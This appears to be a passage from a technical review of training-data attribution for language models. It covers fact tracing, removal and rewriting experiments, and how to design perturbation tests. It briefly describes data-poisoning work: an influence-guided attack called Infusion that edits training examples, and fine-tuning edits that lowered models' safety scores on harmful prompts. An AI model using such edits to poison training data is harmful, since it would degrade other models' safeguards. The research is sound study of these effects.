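In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that uses retraining to decide which queries to ask. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical patterns along with facts about the world. For each, they followed the same steps:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the pattern or fact, and remove them.
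2. Train one model on the full data and another on the remaining sentences.
3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
4. For those queries, score the training sentences with the full model and check whether the removed sentences rank highest.

The third step is the main advance on earlier tests of fact tracing, which could penalise a method for missing a sentence from which the model had learned nothing. This step provides evidence that the answer depended on the removed sentences as a group.

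Each query has a correct version and at least one incorrect version. A model gets it right if it gives the correct version the highest probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by contrastive influence and compared three methods: a plain gradient cosine, TrackStar (which adjusts the gradients using their own statistics) and K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC. All three use normalised gradients from the final checkpoint.

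The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern or fact, for the best of the three methods. The grammar results come from the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern or fact | Correct and incorrect version | Best score-based method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars. / There are all cars. | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
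| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore. / I'm playing anymore. | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself. / The boy hurt herself. | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France. / Paris is in Germany. | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. The plain cosine was consistently the weakest. The percentages for facts are low but far above chance. The search covered five million sentences plus the sentences that stated the fact, so even with 1,000 such sentences, a random pick would be right about 0.02% of the time.

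BM25 gets a perfect result on reflexives because the two versions share every word except "himself" and "herself". Subtracting their BM25 scores therefore amounts to searching for sentences with "himself", which is almost the definition of the pattern. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts because it leaves only "France" against "Germany", so a sentence that mentions France without Paris ranks about as high as one that mentions both.

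Using the correct version alone gave rankings fairly similar to those from the contrast for existential "there", word order in questions, and facts, but the contrast was essential for reflexives and words that need a negation.

### What the factual scores found

Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for facts in the Wikipedia model. Only 19% named both entities, for example both Paris and France, while 66% named just one. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. They overlap with the first two groups because most of them named a correct entity. The paper attributes the fragments to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Some of the other sentences expressed the right relation with a different answer (4% to 9%) or with no entity (2% to 13%).

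A sentence that names only one of the two entities may still have influenced the answer. Training on sentences that contain "France" often makes "France" a more probable answer to many questions, and a model can get a multiple-choice question right for that reason. The scoring is also strict, because only sentences with both entities count as hits in the ranking. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed a fact, they took out every sentence with both entities, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be sentences that they removed.

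Removing facts was also much less effective than removing grammatical patterns. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question. By that measure, the full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the data. The filtered model, trained without the sentences the filter found that named both entities, lost 261 of those facts and kept about 60%. The filter may have missed some sentences, such as "It is the capital of France", which names only France. France is too common for the filter to remove every sentence that mentions it.

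The filtered model lost 261 facts, but accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, which implies that it gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that answers can interfere with one another. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, makes Warsaw a less likely answer to a question about the Czech capital, so Prague can then come first. Chance may also contribute, because each model was trained only once, with its data in an independently drawn order. If so, some of the lost facts may not have depended on the removed sentences.

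The grammatical results were clearer. For the models trained on the most data, removing the pattern lowered accuracy to about chance or below for every pattern except existential "there". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect their filter missed some sentences with existential "there".

### Influential sentences outside the pattern

Many of the other sentences in the top ten for grammar were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, contains no reflexive but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without such sentences, so they could not say whether ranking them highly was an error. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues published an experiment that included this retraining.

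They trained five language models of about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences. They set aside all sentences that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained with the same initial weights and data order.

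The score uses a smooth version of the contrast. Let m be the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, and its gradient is

−σ(−m) ∇m

The gradient of m is the contrast. The factor multiplying it is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.05 when m is 3, so pairs on which the model has low confidence get more weight. Dai and colleagues used one set of sentence pairs to compute the scores and a different set to measure accuracy after retraining.

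Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Some of the largest drops were for phenomena that the original models had hardly learned. Accuracy on one type of question started at 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

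Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on the others by 0.3 points.

Removing the 60,000 best BM25 matches did less damage than removing the influential sentences. This changes the interpretation of BM25's perfect score on reflexives in the other study, because BM25 is very good at finding sentences that look like the query, but in this experiment those sentences mattered less to what the model learned. Sentences that partly matched the structure of the phenomenon were a median of 4.7 times as common in the influential group as in the random group.

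Five phenomena each appeared directly in at least 60,000 sentences. Removing a random 60,000 of those sentences also did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones, though in some cases many direct examples may have remained.

Precision in the top ten therefore probably understates how well influence scores work, because it counts all indirect evidence as a mistake. The two studies used different models and data, so we can't say how many of Sindlinger and colleagues' misses were influential. Dai and colleagues removed sentences in a block of 60,000, so their results don't show that any one sentence had the right score.

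### Rewriting responses instead of removing them

The experiments so far removed whole examples or changed their weight or label. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues kept one half of each training example and replaced the other. They fine-tuned four language models on 64,000 instruction-response pairs and studied whether the models declined to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

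They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on 300 such refusals. They took 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking, calling the two groups "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful". Then they retrained each model with one of four changes: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, replacing their responses with a stock refusal, or replacing them with a stock agreement to answer. The instructions and the order of the data stayed the same.

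Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the forecast. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses worked in both directions. The table shows how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions after training on the stock refusals.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
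|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The scores thus identified examples whose responses were worth changing, although the gain over random examples was small for Gemma3-4B's harmful examples. The models also refused more questions that they should have answered. For Qwen, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 75% to 64% after the harmful examples were rewritten.

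Luo and colleagues also tested whether the largest model refused dangerous requests, and those results were less clear-cut. On one set of harmful prompts, rewriting helpful examples to agree with the user cut the safety score from 0.79 to 0.33. Rewriting random examples cut it to 0.35, so the choice of examples hardly mattered there. On another set, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with helpful examples and to 0.63 with random ones.

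### The scores of the rewritten responses

Luo and colleagues computed scores for the rewritten responses. They took the final checkpoint of the model trained on unchanged data, kept the query's gradient and the curvature fixed, and scored each selected example with its original response and with the stock refusal. The difference between the two scores is exactly the score shift. The shift was positive on average for every group and largest for the harmful examples, whose scores changed from negative to positive.

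They repeated the comparison at checkpoints throughout training with a different method, Bayesian influence functions, which vary the weights slightly at random and measure whether an example's loss and the query's loss rise and fall together. The stock refusals again scored higher than the original responses at each stage.

The shifts help explain why rewriting had a larger effect than deletion. To first order, deleting an example removes its score, while rewriting it removes the old score and adds the new one. If a harmful example scores −1 and its rewritten version scores 10, the forecast gain is 1 for deletion and 11 for rewriting. The smaller effect could easily be lost in the variation between training runs. Luo and colleagues correctly caution that the original score does not forecast the effect of rewriting, but the score shift does.

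They did not test that forecast for individual edits. At the group level, the shifts and the retraining results roughly agree, because rewriting the harmful examples also changed behaviour the most in three of the four models. This support is weak because the harmful examples started with the lowest scores, so replacing every response with a similar refusal would probably raise theirs the most. The queries' target answers were also short refusals, so part of the shift may come from shared wording or format.

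### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the score shift of one edited segment with the effect of retraining on that edit, though several have come close.

The nearest precedent does not involve language. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) studied models that add up many small decision trees and work well on tables of data. They estimated the effect of changing one training label by subtracting the edited example's score from the original's, which gives the score shift with its sign reversed. They then changed the labels of the 0.1% to 2% of examples with the largest predicted effects, retrained the model and measured the loss on a test case.

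All the methods chose better labels to change than random selection did. The best one recalculated the values in the trees with the new label but kept their branches fixed. Brophy and colleagues also retrained with each label changed on its own, so they had both the estimated and the actual effect of single edits. They used these effects to rank examples for batch changes, but when they compared the methods, they correlated the scores for deletions instead. The actual effect of retraining without an example had little correlation with any of the estimates.

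Their deletions also show that the effects of individual examples are not additive. On average, deleting the two examples with the largest effects raised the test loss less than deleting only the one with the largest effect. Deleting one example can change how the trees branch, and deleting a second can undo that change.

Other studies have one half of the comparison, or both halves for different texts:

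- Yeh and colleagues blanked out one harmful word in each of 200 comments and retrained, but did not compare each comment's score shift with the result.
- Grosse and colleagues' scores for reversed facts agree with the reversal curse, but only across different texts and models.
- Brazilek and colleagues scored real edits to Wikipedia, but compared them with other passages and not with the same articles before the edit.
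- Luo and colleagues describe an attack called Infusion, which uses influence functions to choose small changes to training examples. It reliably changed behaviour only in image models, and in language models the effects faded with longer training.

One obstacle is that the predicted effect of a single edit to a large corpus is small. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may easily differ by more.

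## How to run a perturbation test and read its result

Scoring an edited pair takes little computation, so trying hundreds of edits on one query is practical. The hard part is choosing edits that would give different results if the score tracked something other than what it is meant to measure. The steps below combine good practice from past experiments with precautions that some of them lacked.

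1. Choose a query that the model gets right and an original pair from outside the training set.
2. Write down which segment should matter and whether changing it should raise or lower the score.
3. Build matched edits. Some should change that segment, some an irrelevant segment of the same length, and some only the wording around it.
4. Choose the gradient component, the checkpoints and the normalisation.
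5. Score the original and every edited pair, keeping both the dot product and the cosine.
6. Compare each shift with the shifts from many random replacements.
7. Repeat the test with other queries.

Step 4 has to come before any scoring. The Volkswagen pair with an unrelated source scored from 0.006 to 0.437 depending on the component, so someone who chose the component after seeing the scores could defend almost any conclusion. Step 5 keeps both the dot product and the cosine because an edit that changes the first but not the second has mainly changed the length of the gradient.

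Step 6 compares the shift with the shifts that random replacements cause. Suppose changing a month lowers the score by 0.2. The experimenter replaces other words in the pair at random 199 times, and three of those replacements lower the score by at least 0.2. The estimated probability of such a drop from an arbitrary replacement is (1 + 3) / (1 + 199) = 0.02. Lam and colleagues drew their random replacements from 3,003 other pairs but published only averages, so readers cannot compare the shift from a single edit with the distribution of random shifts.

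### An illustration with a date

The following example is invented and gives predictions instead of results. The query is "Die Wahl findet am 12. März statt." with the translation "The election takes place on 12 March.", and only the word "March" counts towards its loss. The original pair is "Der Kurs beginnt am 12. März." and "The class starts on 12 March."

There are three hypotheses about what makes the score high:

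- **Target words:** the pair's target contains "March".
- **Format:** the pair's target is a full sentence ending in a date, whatever the date. *Form Over Content* found this kind of pattern in averages over whole datasets.
- **Mapping:** the pair teaches the model to translate "März" as "March".

| Edit | Edited pair | Target words | Format | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month in target only | Der Kurs beginnt am 12. März. / The class starts on 12 June. | Lower | No change | Below zero |
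| Month in source only | Der Kurs beginnt am 12. Juni. / The class starts on 12 March. | No change | No change | Lower |
| Month in both | Der Kurs beginnt am 12. Juni. / The class starts on 12 June. | Lower | No change | Lower |
| Paraphrase around the date | Kursbeginn: 12. März / Class start: 12 March | No change | Lower | No change |
| Irrelevant word | Der Film beginnt am 12. März. / The movie starts on 12 March. | No change | No change | No change |
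| Whole source | Das Dach ist undicht. / The class starts on 12 March. | No change | No change | Lower |
| Whole target | Der Kurs beginnt am 12. März. / The roof leaks. | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Changing the month in the source and rewriting the sentence as a calendar entry are together enough to tell all three hypotheses apart, provided that only one of them holds. Changing the month in the target is the most obvious edit, but it does not separate word matching from mapping, because the score should drop under both. Replacing the whole target does not separate any of the three.

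Changing the irrelevant word shows how far the score moves when nothing important changes. "Kurs" and "Film" have the same number of letters, as do "class" and "movie", but the experimenter should check that their token counts also match. The pair about the roof and the class gives a baseline for the general effect of seeing "March" in a target, much as deleting the relation did for the Astrobia texts.

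### Four versions of the month

Real scores probably mix these influences. A more sensitive comparison uses all four combinations of source month and target month, and replaces the query's loss with the contrast between "March" and "June". A positive score then means that training on the pair would favour "March" over "June" in the query. This contrast cancels any general increase in the tendency to name a month, so testing the format hypothesis still requires the plain score.

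The last column below gives an example for the output layer. It assumes that the model gives the correct month a probability of 0.9 and the other month 0.01, and that the dot product between the internal states before the two months is 1 when the pair's source month matches the query's and 0.5 when it doesn't.

| Source and target month | Target words | Mapping | Output-layer example |
|---|---|---|---|
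| März, March | 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| März, June | −1 | −1 | −1.890 |
| Juni, March | 1 | 0 | 0.945 |
| Juni, June | −1 | 0 | −0.055 |
| First − second − third + fourth | 0 | 2 | 1.000 |

In the example, changing only the source month raises the score from 0.110 to 0.945, although the pair is now a mistranslation. None of the three hypotheses predicts a rise. The increase comes from the longer gradient of an improbable target word, as in the earlier example with "lightly", and is weak evidence of whether the score follows the mapping.

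The combination in the last row removes this effect. For a given source, let p be the model's probabilities just before the month. The contrast multiplies the product of internal states by p(June) − p(March) + 1 if the target month is "March", and by p(June) − p(March) − 1 if it is "June". The difference is always 2, however confident the model is. The combination is therefore

2 × (h · h′ with "März" − h · h′ with "Juni")

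where h is the query's internal state and h′ the pair's. In the example this is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The terms for the words before the month cancel as well, and those for the full stop nearly do. With cosines the cancellation fails, because each version of the pair has a gradient of a different length.

### Word matching on the same edits

Running BM25 on the same edits shows how much of the pattern a method could produce without the model. In the version that Grosse and colleagues used to pre-select training texts, each shared token adds

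log((C − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

where C is the number of texts in the corpus and n the number that contain the token. In a corpus of a million pairs, a month that occurs in 1,000 of them adds 6.9, and a word that occurs in half of them adds 0.7.

If "März" and "March" are equally rare and BM25 scores both sides of the pair, changing either month lowers the score by 6.9 and changing both lowers it by 13.8. BM25 therefore passes the source-month edit, which looked decisive in the first table. It fails when the scores of all four versions are combined, because the result is always 0 for a method that sums over separate words.

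A formula that multiplied source overlap by target overlap would pass even that test. The experimenter can catch it with a pair that contains two months, such as "Bestellt im März, geliefert im Juni." and "Ordered in March, delivered in June." Swapping the months in the English sentence makes both months wrong in the translation without adding or removing a word, so any method that ignores word order gives the same score as before. The score might also change only because "March" now comes second. Swapping the months in the German sentence as well makes the translation correct again and gives another set of four versions to compare.

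### Substitutes that keep their type

A careless substitute can shift the score for reasons unrelated to the fact it changes. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) gives three criteria for a valid edit: it must change the fact and not just the wording, keep the same type of meaning and grammatical form, and leave the sentence grammatical and plausible. "12 June" is a good substitute for "12 March". "The twelfth of March" fails because it leaves the fact unchanged, "soon" because it is not a date, and "30 February" because that date is impossible.

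Tests that use influence scores also require checking whether the model assigns the substitute a much lower probability than the original, as it probably did with the exclamation mark in the Volkswagen pair.

COVERAGE-TRACE detects omissions in summaries and does not involve training data, but its controls also apply to tests of training-data attribution. Karkehabadi and colleagues took 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, in which one summary included a fact and the other omitted it. They changed the fact in the transcript, kept both summaries fixed, and measured how far each summary's average log-probability per token fell. The drop should be larger for the summary that includes the fact.

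The table gives their results with the language model Falcon-7B. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary with the fact, so 0.5 is chance.

| Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Fact replaced, one substitute | 0.779 |
| Fact replaced, average over up to three substitutes | 0.825 |
| Substitute assigned from another example | 0.533 |
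| Fact deleted | 0.782 |
| Unrelated passage deleted | 0.493 |
| Fact replaced, minus the effect of paraphrasing | 0.610 |

The mismatched substitutes and unrelated deletions did little better than chance, so the method responds to the right passage and not to editing in general. On average, replacing the fact with a careful substitute had no clear advantage over deleting it. In the paraphrase control, Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording the fact, and much of the method's advantage over chance disappeared. The same subtraction is easy with influence scores, by scoring several paraphrases of the original pair and subtracting their average shift from the shift for the changed date.

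Using several substitutes also makes the result depend less on which ones are chosen. When substitutes were drawn at random from those available, the standard deviation of the result between draws was 0.0125 with one substitute and 0.0065 with two.

Even careful editing rules produce faulty edits. One substitute for "the internet" was "online access", which hardly changes the meaning. An automated check flagged 12 of the 80 pairs for faults such as changing part of a longer word or leaving a second mention of the fact untouched, and another 16 needed human review. Leaving out the 12 flagged pairs changed the result for several substitutes only from 0.825 to 0.821. The method can also fail with a valid edit. When the transcript's "two years" became "four years", a summary that mentioned "several years" responded slightly more than one that mentioned "two years".

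### Checking an edit token by token

An influence score is a sum, so software can show how much each token contributes. The double sum derived earlier for the output layer holds for any linear layer. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution in large models, uses this by storing each token's layer input and output gradient separately, so it can compare every token of the query with every token of the training text. In the date example, this would show whether a shift comes from the two months or from something else, such as the full stops.

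An edit affects the terms of the score differently depending on how the score is divided. Dividing it by predicted token gives each word its own term of the loss. If the edit changes only the month in the target, the terms for all earlier words must stay the same, so any change there points to a mistake in the code. Grosse and colleagues instead divide the score by the position at which the weights receive their update. The term for a position then also reflects the words that come after it, so editing the month can change the terms for earlier words.

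Grosse and colleagues warn that their highlights fall one token early. When learning to predict "George" makes a text influential, the highlight falls on "President", the word before it. They also found it hard to learn much from whether a token's contribution was positive or negative. As an alternative, they tried estimating the effect of erasing a token, either as a prediction target, by removing its term from the loss, or as an input, by setting its embedding to zero. They did not consider setting the embedding to zero satisfactory. A changed month affects the score both as a target and as an input, and removing only its loss term helps to separate the two effects.

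A word's highlight may not match the effect of replacing it. If the month has a high token-level score but replacing it changes nothing, the model may be learning only that some month belongs there. Replacing a well-learned word often shifts the score a lot, even when the word has almost no highlight. In the output-layer example, the original month contributed only 0.110, but changing it moved the score by 2.

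Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied the same problem in whole documents. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and checked how accurately it had learned them. Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and the usual score averages them with all the others. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient for a token with predicted probability p is

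∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The expression in the last bracket is the negative log-odds. Its gradient has the same direction as the usual gradient but lacks the factor 1 − p, so for a token with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundred times shorter.

In one test, each fact had 50 supporting documents, mixed with others that imitated the wording of the query. With a plain gradient dot product, only 1% of the top 50 documents supported the fact. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. An edit to a long document may therefore barely change the plain dot product, even when it changes the only word that matters.

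Applying log-odds to the training pairs in the date example would change the four scores to about 1.10, −1.91, 0.95 and −0.55. The source-month edit would then lower the score slightly instead of raising it. But the model trains on the usual loss, so the new scores no longer predict the effect of a training step. They may still be better for finding the texts from which the model learned a fact, since the usual gradient shrinks once the model has learned it. Using a separate fact-tracing dataset, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that the attribution method TRAK ranked highest, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with log-odds. Counting only the top ten tokens made little further difference in that test.

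Berdoz and colleagues also highlight individual tokens, based on how each token's log-probability differs between their two trained copies of the model. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome, the highlights included the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", which appears in both texts. They note that they have not established whether the highlighted words caused anything. Replacing those words and scoring the text again would test whether the highlights predict how the method's score changes, and retraining on the edited text would test whether they predict how the model changes.

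### Comparing the result with other methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives reason to be careful when choosing a second attribution method to confirm a shift. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods of four kinds, based on loss gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

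Researchers drew random pairs of documents and measured how well one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap paired with embeddings. Gradient methods agreed little with the others, and the pattern was similar across models. If BM25 or an embedding score shifts in the same way as a gradient score, that is therefore weak support for the gradient score, and a different shift is no reason to reject it.

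Rank correlations were much lower, even between gradient methods. They were negligible between plain gradient similarity and an influence function, although each predicted the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth's prediction model can use a negative weight, fitted separately for each test case, so it does equally well when one method reverses the other's order. Correlations of opposite sign then cancel in the average. This is a more likely explanation than theirs, that methods can agree on the relative importance of two documents without agreeing on the whole ranking, because two methods that order 75% of random pairs the same way must have a Kendall's rank correlation of about 0.5. A reversed order matters a great deal in a perturbation test because it turns a predicted benefit into a predicted harm.

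They also inspected 60 comparisons by hand. BM25 often matched documents because they contained the same stock instructions, while gradients and embeddings more often matched the structure of the task or the answer. If the texts in a perturbation test share a template, the experimenter should therefore run BM25 with and without the template.

### Passing and failing

Passing a test supports a hypothesis only if competing hypotheses predict a different result. A method that merely matches words would also pass a test that only checks whether the score drops when "March" becomes "June" in the target. The four-way comparison is stronger because simple word matching would give a result of zero. Passing it shows only that the target month matters more to the score when the source month matches, not that the method understands translation.

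A failure may come from the model rather than the attribution method. *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Fadaee and Monz, 2020) made trivial changes to source sentences and found unexpected changes in the translations for 26% of the variations with recurrent networks and 19% with Transformers. If a model translates two nearly identical sentences very differently, a large difference between their attribution scores may be accurate. An experimenter can check this by translating both versions and comparing the probabilities of the words that should not have changed. A score that stays the same when the source month changes may also be correct if the model never learned to use the month, so the procedure starts with a query that the model gets right.

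The comparison is also harder to interpret if the model trained on the original pair but not on the edited one, because it may have memorised the original month. If so, the original has a small gradient and the edited pair a large one, regardless of what the edit means. Lam and colleagues avoided this by taking both pairs from outside the training set. But the result of such a test predicts what training on these pairs would do and cannot show what the model learned from its training data.

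To check the forecast, the experimenter has to train the model. Replaying one training run exactly avoids the variation between random seeds that makes single edits hard to measure. Liu and colleagues did this for deletions, removing each of 50 text blocks in turn from a run of 16 updates. They kept the initial weights and numerical settings fixed and recorded the loss on 64 other blocks. The rank correlation between the EK-FAC scores and the actual changes in loss was 0.66 for GPT-2, 0.43 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.40 for an OLMo model with 7 billion. Replacing a block with an edited copy, instead of removing it, would test the score shift directly. The result would hold for that one run, and other seeds might give different effects.

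If the four-way comparison came out positive for 18 of 20 independently chosen queries, the probability of doing at least that well by coin flips would be about 0.0002. The same calculation can't be done for repeated edits to a single sentence, because a hundred edits to one query still count as one query. A good result with dates also may not extend to other kinds of facts. In the summary experiments, the method scored 0.888 for quantities but only 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions.
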